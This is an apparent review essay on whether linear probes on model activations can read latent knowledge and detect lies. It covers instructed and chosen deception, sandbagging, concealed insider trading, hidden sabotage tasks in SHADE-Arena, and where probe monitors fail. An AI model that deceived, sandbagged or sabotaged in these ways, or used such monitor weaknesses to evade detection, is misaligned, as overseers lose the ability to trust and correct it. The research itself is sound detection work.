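Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, using logic problems rather than stored facts. They wrote out 30 patterns of argument on 20 topics each, which gave 600 arguments. The model reads the premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Each argument appears twice, once with the right conclusion and once with a conclusion made wrong by a single edit, such as reversing its meaning. They trained linear probes on 29 patterns and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every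 pattern.

Their output baseline is the margin, the difference between the raw scores that the model gives to the two possible answers:

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

A model that has to choose one of the two words outputs YES if m is above zero. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
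| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gain from the probe | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 0.6B model answered YES all 1,200 times, although its margins were usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. The margins were all positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margin is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one, the model answers YES to both, even though it ranks them correctly. Someone who compared only these answers with the probe would mistakenly conclude that the model was hiding nearly everything it had worked out. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to about 2.93, accuracy rose to 81.0% on patterns they had not used to set it. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect (81.4%), mainly because they shifted the margins so that about half fell below zero.

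The threshold matters in other models too. Across 90 ways of posing the task to five models from three families, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The drop from 4B to 8B in the first row has a different cause, which is that the 8B model gave 113 answers containing neither YES nor NO. It reached 94.3% when it had to choose between them.

The probe's AUROC in the 0.6B model is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the signal reflects whether the conclusion is plausible in itself. A probe scored 0.817 when the model saw only the conclusion, compared with 0.962 for the same type of probe when the model also saw the premises. The exception was a set of wrong conclusions that used the same words as the right ones but with the roles swapped. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model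 must have used the premises.

To remove plausibility entirely, Villuri and colleagues built a second task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as "move 3 units left", and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. The wrong positions are the correct endpoints of other routes, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether the claim is true, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. On routes of four to six moves, which the 0.6B model couldn't solve, its margin scored 0.538 and the probe, which had almost nothing to detect, scored 0.581. On routes of two or three moves, where the model could do part of the work, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

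The probe thus gained most where the model was partly competent, little where the model couldn't do the task, and least where it was almost always right. Two tasks and a few models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A model that can't solve a problem has no correct answer for a probe to read, and a model whose margin already ranks nearly every case correctly leaves little room for improvement. Even so, the probe caught some of the stronger models' errors. On the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong, a probe gave the right answer 63.4% of the time.

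The earlier paper *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that probing improved accuracy by very different amounts in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, the probe beat the output by less than one point on general yes/no questions (62.5% against 61.8%), by 4.5 points on science questions (88.6% against 84.1%), and by more than 20 points on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims (71.0% against 50.4%). The output baseline there was whichever of "true" and "false" the model assigned the higher probability. A badly placed threshold would produce an accuracy of about 50%, so a correction like Villuri's might have removed part of the gap.

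Liu, Casper and colleagues offer the related explanation that the probes were better calibrated. When a well-calibrated probe assigns answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right. In most disagreements between probe and output, at least one of them was uncertain. CREAK was the only dataset in which they found many cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong. The output also contained information that the probe lacked, since a weighted average of the two reached 90.5% on the science questions.

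The probes in that study also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu, Casper and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled questions, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 points on the yes/no questions. Anyone with enough labels to train a probe should therefore also try using them to improve the model's answers.

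### Facts never stored and facts not retrieved

A model may fail to complete a fact because it never stored it, as with most events after its knowledge cutoff, or because it stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it. A probe can help only in the second case. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using only the models' behaviour. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

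To test whether a model has stored a fact, the model receives the original passage up to the answer, typically about 100 words. It then either continues the sentence or answers a question about it. The fact counts as encoded if the model gets either task right in more than half of the gradable attempts. To count as known, the fact must pass the same test on four questions without the passage. Two of these ask in the direction of the text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

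In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. If a probe could find a signal only for the remaining facts, its AUROC would be at most 0.64 in the smallest model and 0.97 in the largest, by the formula above. A 1B model is therefore a poor choice for probing on facts like these, whatever the method.

The strongest models, such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the failures to 11–12%. The gap between encoding and recall was especially large for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages but directly recalled only 63.3%. For the most visited pages, it encoded 99.5% and directly recalled 84.6%. Small models much more often failed to encode obscure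 facts at all.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact needs to pass only one of two tests to be encoded but all four to be known. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others and regardless of context, would appear to encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Results for the same fact are surely correlated, so the actual distortion is smaller. The gap is also partly real, since GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the text and 74% when it was reversed.

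Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account of the same study, distinguish recalling an answer from recognizing it among several options. The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. Judging a finished statement is closer to recognition than to recall, so this result supports the suspicion that a know-rate based on completions underestimates how many facts a probe can work with.

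### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared probes and outputs on the same scale. For each question, they collect many candidate answers and score each one. Knowledge of the answer is then

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

where each pair consists of a right and a wrong answer. External knowledge uses scores based on the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge uses a linear probe. If the internal figure is clearly higher than every external one, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

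One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, so K = 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave K = 0.625. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly and put "Volvo Buses" at the top, although the model never produced this answer in 1,000 attempts.

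Gekhman and colleagues ran the comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Internal knowledge exceeded the best external measure by 40% on average. The gap was 57% in Gemma-2-9B but only 14% in Llama-3-8B, even though the two models had almost the same accuracy with greedy decoding (22.7% and 22.1%). So a researcher can't use a model's accuracy to predict how much a probe will add.

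These gains look far larger than the 0.008 that Villuri and colleagues measured at 8B, and the difficulty of the questions may be the reason. Qwen3-8B ranked nearly all the logic problems correctly from its output alone, whereas the three models answered only about a fifth of Gekhman's questions correctly. Gekhman's questions are closer in difficulty to the short routes in the ant task, where the probe also gained the most. A misplaced threshold can't explain the larger gains, because K depends only on how the answers to one question rank against each other.

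Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly. This is sensible whenever a model's know-rate is low, because a label is little use for training if the activations contain nothing that corresponds to it. But it might also have led the probe to learn some differences in style, because the right answers in the training data came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from random sampling at a high temperature, which tends to produce odder text. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

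For 7.2% of the questions, the right answer never appeared in 1,000 samples and had an output probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2%, with greedy decoding, to 23.7%. Accuracy was 32.0% when the right answer was added to the candidates wherever it was missing. If the probe's rankings reflect knowledge, greedy decoding missed about a third of what these models knew.

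Calderon and colleagues suggest that such hidden knowledge may be facts that the model can recall in some contexts but not others. One could test this by giving Gekhman's models a passage that leads up to each missing answer. If the models then produced the answers, the right prompt would reveal the same knowledge as the probe.

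## Does probing for lies need a more capable model than probing for false statements?

A researcher can write the false statements used to test a truth probe, so the model only has to judge them. In a study of lying, the model normally has to produce the falsehood too. It must know the right answer and give a different one because of an instruction or a goal. A model that writes "Chicago is in Canada" because it never learned otherwise has made a mistake, and a lie detector shouldn't flag it.

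Any of these conditions can fail. A small model may not know the answer. It may know the answer but follow instructions so poorly that it answers truthfully even when asked to lie. It may also say something false without lying. Cooney points out that a role-play prompt may lead a model to adopt the character's false belief. In principle, then, detecting lies requires a more capable model. Not all the results fit this, though. One study found that probes performed close to chance on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while another found them almost perfect on a model with 1 billion.

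It also isn't obvious when a model counts as believing something. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept any of three kinds of evidence. The conversation may contain clear proof, such as the output of a tool the model has just used. The model may reliably give the answer once researchers remove whatever pushed it to say otherwise. Or it may have done so well on its training text that it must have absorbed the fact. Removing the pressure is the most useful check for comparing models, because researchers can run it on each model separately, much as they measure a know-rate. The definition of lying depends on belief rather than truth, so a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" to deceive would be lying.

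### Instructed and chosen deception

In most experiments, the researcher tells the model to lie, usually in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). To do this, the model needs to know the fact and follow the instruction. A model can also choose to deceive without being asked, because a falsehood serves some other goal, such as hiding a forbidden action from a supervisor. It then has to work out that the truth would interfere with that goal, and it may have to keep its story consistent over a long exchange.

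A model should need more capability to lie by choice than to lie when instructed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are fairly confident that current models can carry out a complicated plan of deception only if they write long chains of thought, the reasoning text that some models produce before they answer. They expect simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms. If they are right, a probe that detects instructed lies may miss lies the model chooses to tell, even if the model is capable of both.

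### An argument for the wrong option

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, in subjects such as business ethics, nutrition and US foreign policy. The researchers reduced each question to two options and screened the questions for how much they depend on recall and how persuasively each option could be argued. The model then wrote a short argument for its assigned option. The researchers allowed it to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy and told it not to mention the other option. An evaluator model checked that each argument supported the assigned option. The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last token.

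The probe was tested on four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion. Its accuracy was near 50% at 1.5B, 70–80% in the larger Qwen models and over 90% in the 7B reasoning model. In the models where it worked, the probe was most accurate about two-thirds of the way through the layers and close to chance in the early ones.

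The honest and deceptive prompts differ only in the assigned option, and neither contains an instruction to lie that a probe could detect. The probe needs some sign that the assigned option is wrong, which the model can provide only if it can tell which option is right. By the formula in the last section, for a probe to reach 80% accuracy, the model must be able to tell which option is right on at least 60% of the questions, unless the probe also picks up hints from the wording.

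So the probe may have failed at 1.5B because the model didn't know the answers, but Boxo and colleagues don't describe checking whether each model knew them. The smaller models were also worse at the task itself. The evaluation classified 66.5% of the responses from Qwen 1.5B as deceptive, compared with 79.2% from Qwen 14B. Filtering out arguments for the wrong side helps with that problem, but it doesn't remove arguments that a model wrote without knowing whether they were true.

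Boxo and colleagues suggest that activation width is important for successful probing, and larger models have wider activations. But width can't explain why the 7B reasoning model did better than the 7B Qwen model. The extra training for reasoning is a more likely cause, perhaps because it made the model better at working out which option was right. Boxo and colleagues also concede that asking for a wrong argument may not produce true deception. A debater who argues for an assigned side, for example, isn't lying in the usual sense.

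### Telling the model to lie

The near-perfect results come from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), a single-author study of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. Kumar chose instruction-tuned models because they would comply with requests to deceive, and Gemma 3 because its architecture is much the same at every size. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt to answer honestly and once with a system prompt to give a deliberately false answer. The probe was again a logistic regression on the last token of the response.

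| Gemma 3 model | AUROC | "Deceptive" answers that contained the right answer (%) | Average AUROC under eight style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 28.8 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 40.8 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 34.3 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 38.4 | 0.485 |

Between 29% and 41% of the supposed lies contained the correct answer. Kumar kept these failed lies in the data and, for two of the models, scored them separately. The 4B model's probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on the successful lies and 0.999 on the failed ones, and the 27B model's probe had 1.000 and 0.998. A probe that detected false answers should have done much worse on the failed lies, since those answers were true. The obvious explanation, which Kumar also favours, is that the probes detect that the model has been instructed to deceive.

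Two other results support the same conclusion. The AUROC already exceeds 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, whereas Boxo and colleagues found almost nothing that early. A classifier that used only the text of the responses scored about 0.56 at 1B and just below 0.5 at 27B, so the wording did little to distinguish the two conditions. But the activation at the last token also depends on the system prompt, which always differs between them.

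The check for failed lies was crude, since it only looked for the correct answer as a string of characters. When the 4B model replied that *South Pacific* takes place during World War II, the reply counted as a lie because the answer key said "WWII". The 1B model had the fewest failed lies, possibly in part because it didn't know the answers and so couldn't reveal them. The check also doesn't confirm that the model answered correctly under the honest prompt.

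The two studies are therefore compatible. A 1B model can represent the instruction to give a false answer without knowing the right one, and a probe can score almost perfectly on Kumar's data by detecting that instruction. In Boxo's data, the model has to know which option is right. The studies also used different model families, and Boxo's models wrote whole arguments about harder subjects. They report different measures too, but guessing gives 0.5 on both, so the choice of measure can't explain why one result is near chance and the other is nearly perfect. Running both sets of prompts on the same models would show how much of the gap comes from the instruction.

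Detecting the instruction can still be useful, because someone monitoring a model may want to know that it has been told to deceive, even if its current answer is correct. But the result at 1B doesn't show that a 1B model is capable enough for a probe to detect the lies themselves.

### Answering like a pirate

Kumar then added a style to both system prompts, such as answering like a pirate, a five-year-old or Shakespeare, and applied the old probe without retraining it. The last column of the table above shows the averages over eight styles. The probe held up best on the 4B model and did no better than guessing on the 27B model.

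Kumar concludes that the decline with size was entirely an artefact of narrow training data, rather than a sign that larger models are harder to probe. Kumar argues that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues the probe had learned. When Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training set and tested on the other four, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B.

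The paper's figures suggest that most of the improvement came from the change of layer rather than the varied training data. In the second experiment, the probes read the 27B model at layer 34 instead of layer 27, and one of them was trained without any added styles. That probe averaged 0.921 on the four held-out styles, compared with 0.485 for the original probe at layer 27. Varied training data added another 0.062, so about seven eighths of the improvement came with the new layer. For childlike answers, the AUROC rose from 0.441 to 1.000 without varied training data.

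Kumar's second experiment largely undermines the claim that larger models are harder to probe. With the narrow training data, the averages were 0.916 at 4B and 0.921 at 27B. Both layers had looked excellent on the plain data, so a researcher who checked only that data could easily have chosen the fragile layer. Kumar didn't repeat the experiment at 1B or 12B, or with another model family.

The improved probes may still be detecting the request for a false answer, since every deceptive prompt in the style test began with one, whatever the style. Kumar accepts that varied training may only have produced a more robust detector of such requests, and that settling the question would require examples of deception that no system prompt asked for.

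Probes trained on one of Kumar's datasets also transferred badly to the others. The probe trained on factual questions scored 0.217 at 1B and 0.147 at 27B on a set where the model's statements contradict its own estimated beliefs. These scores are inverted, as those of truth probes are on negated statements. Retraining at the layer that suited the target dataset didn't help on average at 12B or 27B, the only sizes Kumar tried. The poor transfer fits what Smith and his co-authors expect, which is that different kinds of deception have separate mechanisms. It could also mean that each probe had learned the prompts of its own dataset.

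### Models that wouldn't underperform

Kumar had planned a fourth dataset, on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A science question was usable only if the model answered it correctly under an honest prompt and wrongly under a prompt that told it to underperform. Out of up to 2,000 questions per model, there was one usable example at 1B, one at 4B, and none at 12B or 27B, so Kumar dropped the dataset.

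Kumar attributes this mainly to low compliance, but doesn't report how many questions failed each condition and allows that the questions may have been too hard for the smaller models or the prompt too weak. The 27B model most likely knew at least some of the answers but didn't sandbag when prompted. A researcher can't test a sandbagging detector on a model that won't sandbag, however much it knows. A firmer prompt might be enough to make it sandbag, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge would need easier questions or have to be replaced.

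### Llama-3.3-70B

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing probes on deception that the model itself chooses. It used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was among the more capable models whose weights anyone could download. Probing requires access to the weights because it reads the model's activations. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 paper tested its probes on cases where the model conceals insider trading and where it sandbags safety evaluations. Of the probes compared, logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception.

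The training data was much simpler than the tests. According to Cooney, it combined honest or deceptive system prompts with short factual statements cut off five words before the end, so the probe learned from the instruction, before the model had completed any falsehood. The probe still worked on insider trading, which suggests that a 70B model represents being told to lie and concealing a trade in partly similar ways. Kumar's probes, trained on a similar contrast, did not generalize this way.

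The study's best-known result is that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a set of role-play scenarios. The AUROC, which Kumar cites as 0.999, doesn't depend on the threshold, so the probe still ranks deceptive responses above honest ones. But it is much less useful for flagging deceptive responses than it seemed.

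Cooney then trained the same kind of probe on other models and tested it on trivia questions. For each model, Cooney kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. The table shows seven of the models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies the probe flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. The capability index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, summarizes benchmark results.

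| Model | Capability index | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 |

The two 4B models come from successive generations of one family, and the probe does far better on the newer one, Qwen3.5-4B. It also does better on Qwen3.5-4B than on Llama-3.3-70B, which has more than 17 times as many parameters. Missing knowledge can't account for these differences, because every model could answer its questions correctly. The more capable models may represent the difference between honesty and lying more clearly, or they may follow the instruction to lie more consistently. Cooney didn't distinguish between these explanations. Capability also doesn't fully predict how well the probe works, as the results for Llama-3.3-70B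 and Kimi K2.6 show. Across models with an index score, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy ranges from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector.

Probes on Gemma 3 27B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 in Cooney's study and an AUROC of 1.000 in Kumar's. The studies used different measures, but their tests differed more. Kumar trained and tested the probe on the same pair of conditions, while Cooney tested the probe on prompts unlike its training data, with a threshold set on ordinary chat.

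### Sabotage, hints and censorship

The largest study so far, *Telling FIBS*, used 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the last reply contains a knowing falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI made about three quarters of them by taking an existing conversation and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false "Yes" or "No". The model under study wrote almost none of this text, so it doesn't need to be good at lying. It only has to recognise whether the last reply contradicts what came before.

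The researchers probed nine models: several sizes of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, and the very large Kimi K3. They needed modern models with public weights to test whether probes can monitor models close to the frontier. In the main test, SHADE-Arena, a model works as an agent on an ordinary task. In some runs, it is also told to carry out a hidden side task, so the sabotage is instructed. After each step, the researchers ask whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. They fill in "Yes" and "No" in turn, and use the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

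The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on a second set of tasks, BashArena. The best language-model monitors given only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the Kimi K3 monitor.

The design also addresses the main weakness of Kumar's test. The steps before the sabotage begins count as honest, even though the agent already has its secret instructions, so a probe that only detected those instructions would raise false alarms on all of them. In one run that Hollinsworth and colleagues show in full, the probe's score crosses the threshold just as the sabotage starts.

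Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family, and the wording of the question mattered much more there. AUROC varied by up to 0.33 between three phrasings on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen3.5 models from 9B up. A poor result from a 2B model may therefore be due as much to the question's wording as to the model. Among the large models, the probe's design mattered most on Kimi K3, where an ensemble of ordinary linear probes scored 0.89 and two designs that combine information across layers and tokens scored 0.98. On the other larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of each other.

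Two further tests contain no instruction to lie. In one, the researchers kept MMLU questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. The probe had to detect whether the model had abandoned its original answer. It did worst on the two models with the fewest active parameters, the weights a model uses for any one token (the largest Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion of its 397 billion). From Qwen3.5-9B upwards, the best probe was close to perfect, but so was an output baseline that used the model's probabilities for admitting or denying the hint's influence. The probe could therefore add little, as with the logic problems in the last section.

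The other test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. The prompt doesn't ask for a falsehood, so this is closer to chosen deception, although the model may be repeating a habit learned in training rather than planning to deceive. A language model without this censorship picked out the clearly deceptive and clearly truthful answers. All the probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Labeling an answer deceptive doesn't prove that the model believed it was false, but the same model gave both kinds of answer, so it could at least state the truth. The larger Qwen3.5 models gave fewer false answers, leaving fewer lies to test on.

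## How do researchers choose their models, and do results on small models carry over to larger ones?

A 1B model may not know the facts it is supposed to lie about, while the larger Qwen3.5 models told few political falsehoods for a probe to detect. The right model depends on the research question, and researchers have chosen models for very different reasons. The table below compares eight studies, including two not discussed earlier. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others.

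| Study | Year | Models | Reason given | What the choice ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | 2022 | Six models, up to 11B | None, but the list covers three architectures | Isolating the effect of size |
| Marks and Tegmark | 2023, revised 2024 | LLaMA-2 7B, 13B, 70B | None for the family; easy statements, to keep ability out of the comparison | Conclusions about other families |
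| Mallen and colleagues | 2023 | Pythia 410M to 12B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | None | Answers that people can't check |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 2025 | Small custom networks, Pythia-6.9B | Public checkpoints from the whole of training | Models with modern amounts of training |
| *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* | 2025 | 16 models, 3B to 15B, from four families | Public weights, consumer-grade hardware | Large models |
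| Kumar | 2026 | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | Compliance with requests to deceive; similar architecture at every size | Base models, other families |
| Ying and colleagues | 2026 | Llama-3.3-70B; smaller Llama and Qwen2.5 models as a check | None for the main model | Models released after 2024 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3, Kimi K3 | Public weights, close to the frontier | Closed models |

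Only Marks and Tegmark, Kumar, and Hollinsworth and colleagues gave reasons for their choice of models that concern what the models can do. The others gave practical reasons or none. Some studies also used benchmark scores, but mostly in the analysis. Bao and Cooney, for example, used them to interpret differences between the models they had tested.

The simplest solution is to choose easy statements, as Marks and Tegmark did, because even a fairly small model has learned which country Paris is in. But this limits the study to easy facts, and it can't get a model to lie.

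### Open weights, memory and storage

Companies that offer a closed model through an online interface return its text and sometimes a few output probabilities, but not its activations, so only the developers and outsiders with special access can probe it. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) included GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *Seamless Deception*, a study of models that conceal knowledge, but used only the models' text. They want developers to give auditors the weights of new models.

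Memory also limits which models researchers can use. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8B model take up 16 GB and those of a 70B model 140 GB. A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 GB even at one byte each. This is why studies on consumer hardware tend to stop at around 15B, and why Bao and colleagues rounded the weights of their 70B models.

Activations add to the cost. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers per token in each. Storing all of them takes

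80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB per token

Storing activations from every layer of a 70B model for a thousand answers of 200 tokens each would take about 260 GB. Storing only those for the last token of each answer would take 1.3 GB, but researchers couldn't find out later whether another token would have worked better. To save computation and storage, Ying and colleagues kept every layer of their models up to 8B, every second layer at 14B and every fifth at 70B. Every fifth layer of the 70B model takes the same space per token as all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations are half as wide.

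Researchers who skip layers when probing a large model could miss the best one. Kumar's probe on the 27B Gemma model went from useless to good on unfamiliar styles when it moved by seven layers. Skipping layers could therefore make a large model look worse than a small one on which researchers tested every layer.

Most recent studies use the Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, though studies from 2026 that aim to test frontier models use Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi. Older models are still common. Ying and colleagues, for example, used Llama-3.3-70B in a paper published in February 2026, when the model was more than a year old. Their results are easier to compare with the best-known study of probes for strategic deception, which used the same model. But because researchers keep using it, much of the evidence about "large" models comes from a model that newer and much smaller ones may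 match in capability, as Qwen3.5-4B did in Cooney's comparison.

### Training the gap into a small model

A weak model has little knowledge that it fails to express, so it is poorly suited to studying latent knowledge. Mallen and colleagues addressed this by deliberately creating a gap between a model's knowledge and its answers, in the same kind of "quirky" models on which EleutherAI tested VINC-S. They assembled 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and gave a fictional character, Bob, a wrong rule for answering each set. In one set, Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. In another, he accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high, as in 45 + 32 = 87.

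Fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 "quirky" models, trained to follow a rule that produces wrong answers only when the prompt named Bob rather than Alice. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Afterward, even a model with 410M parameters could have the right answer somewhere in its activations while giving the wrong one.

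The hardest test mimics a supervisor who can check only easy cases. Mallen and colleagues trained the probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested it on the hardest quarter in Bob's. They measured the share of the performance gap that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe that learned Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe that learned the correct answers in Alice's contexts. Both use the last layer and measure agreement with the truth on hard questions. On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when training and testing covered questions of all difficulties.

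Bob's training had removed hardly any information. A probe trained with correct labels in Bob's own contexts scored 0.862, against 0.867 in Alice's. The difficulty was finding a direction that works in both without using labels from Bob's contexts. Probes on the middle layers usually found one, while those on late layers were more likely to reproduce the model's upcoming answer. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer that achieved at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing in Alice's contexts. If the best layer scored 0.95 there, they took the first to reach about 0.93.

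Averaged over datasets and methods, recovery rose with the capability of the base model. On Mistral-7B, for example, the best methods recovered 87% of the gap, and the ceiling was 0.95. Parameter count explains recovery less well. Pythia-12B is the largest of the eight models but much less capable than Mistral-7B. Leaving it out changes each method's average by no more than about one percentage point, so the probes can't have done much better on it than on the others.

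Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, whose performance did not vary significantly between models. It learns what the probe outputs across all layers normally look like on Alice's easy questions, then flags examples that deviate. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The detector must respond to how the model arrives at its answer, and not only to the name Bob, which any of these models could represent, because it did worst on three datasets where the model answered in much the same way for both names. Performance may have been similar across models because detecting an unusual way of answering requires a less capable model than knowing the right answer does.

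The fine-tuning can't create a gap between the floor and the ceiling if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On hard questions about who wrote a book, both were 0.64. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in learning Bob's rule, but the low ceiling suggests that the models also knew little about who wrote obscure books.

The quirky models are a reasonable stand-in for a model that has learned to make mistakes from flawed data, even though it could do better. Mallen and colleagues give the example of a model that is fine-tuned partly on insecure code and then writes insecure code when the prompt resembles those examples. A probe trained on code that people can check might flag security holes in code that people can't check.

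Quirky models are a poor stand-in for a model that deceives in pursuit of a goal, because they have no goal and only answer in one of two ways depending on the name in the prompt. Alice's contexts also supply examples where the model is known to rely on the truth. Mallen and colleagues point out that a deceptive model might never do so, and might give correct answers only on questions where people can check them. A probe trained on those questions could then learn to predict what the model would show people instead of what is true.

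The result also depends on how the researchers train the gap into the model. When they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over every model except Pythia-12B. Developers normally train all the weights, and for much longer, so truth may be harder to read in a model whose mistakes come from ordinary training. A model with only two characters to imitate also has ample capacity to represent what both would answer. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that an ordinary language model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows in most contexts, where she is irrelevant to the text.

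### From 8 billion to 70 billion parameters

Some results carry over to a model nine times as large. Ying and colleagues trained probes on statements that are true by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic or within a work of fiction, then tested them on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a short biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and as honest if it kept its own answer to a similar prompt. The table shows the probes' AUROC.

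| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Model size changes the result by at most 0.03, while instruction tuning changes it by 0.12 to 0.15. For this test, the 8B chat model is therefore a better guide than the 70B base model to how a probe will do on the 70B chat model. The researchers saw a similar effect of tuning in Qwen2.5. A probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying together detected sycophantic lies well in the 70B model, so the poor transfer doesn't mean that the model lacks the information.

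Instruction tuning can make probing easier. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tested 16 models, with a tuned counterpart for every base model, and linear probes did better on the tuned ones. The task was to sort statements into true, false and neither, which doesn't involve sycophancy. Tuning may make plain truth easier to read while moving the model's representation of sycophantic lies away from that of plain truth. Either way, researchers can't assume that results on a base model will hold for the chat model that people will use.

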